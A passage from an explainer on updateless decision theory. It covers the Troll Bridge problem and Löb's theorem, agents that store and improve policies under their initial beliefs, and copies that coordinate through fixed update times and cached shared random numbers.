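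Demski's method probably fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment, to learn what happens. Demski sketches a proof that the agent will eventually conclude that crossing is always bad:

1. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing is bad. It would then cross only as an experiment, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would indeed be bad.
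2. The agent can prove this conditional statement. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.
3. The agent therefore proves that crossing is bad and stops crossing except as an experiment.

Choosing the policy earlier only postpones this conclusion. Demski also points out that the agent is committed to the policy it chooses, so it cannot keep thinking about which policy to use unless the policy itself allows it.

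### Improving a stored policy

An agent could instead store a policy, keep searching for better ones, and act on the best it has found so far. To remain updateless, it must keep judging policies by their expected reward under its initial beliefs. If it judged them by its current beliefs after seeing tails in counterfactual mugging, it would replace "pay" with "refuse".

Comparing two policies often takes little compute. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has a simulator, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate a policy's expected reward to within 0.01 with 95% probability. Finding a better policy to test is the hard part. The agent can stop searching at any time, but without an upper bound on the best reward, it cannot tell how much reward it is missing.

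Copies that improve their policies separately can also follow different policies for a time. In the two-button game, suppose both copies begin with "press 1" and one discovers "press 2" and switches to it before the other does. If they act then, their reward falls from 100 to 0. They can avoid this by agreeing to adopt new policies only at fixed times, provided that each copy completes the same search by then.

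Copies can store random numbers as well as policies. Suppose a town has two coffee shops, and two copies earn 1 if they go to the same shop and an opponent goes to the other. If the opponent knows their policy but not their coin flips, they earn 0 with any fixed choice. If each copy flips its own fair coin, their expected reward is 1/4, since they choose the same shop half the time and the opponent misses them in half of those cases. *Cached correlated randomization* suggests generating and storing random numbers in advance, so that later copies can use the same ones. The copies then always choose the same shop, and their expected reward rises to 1/2.
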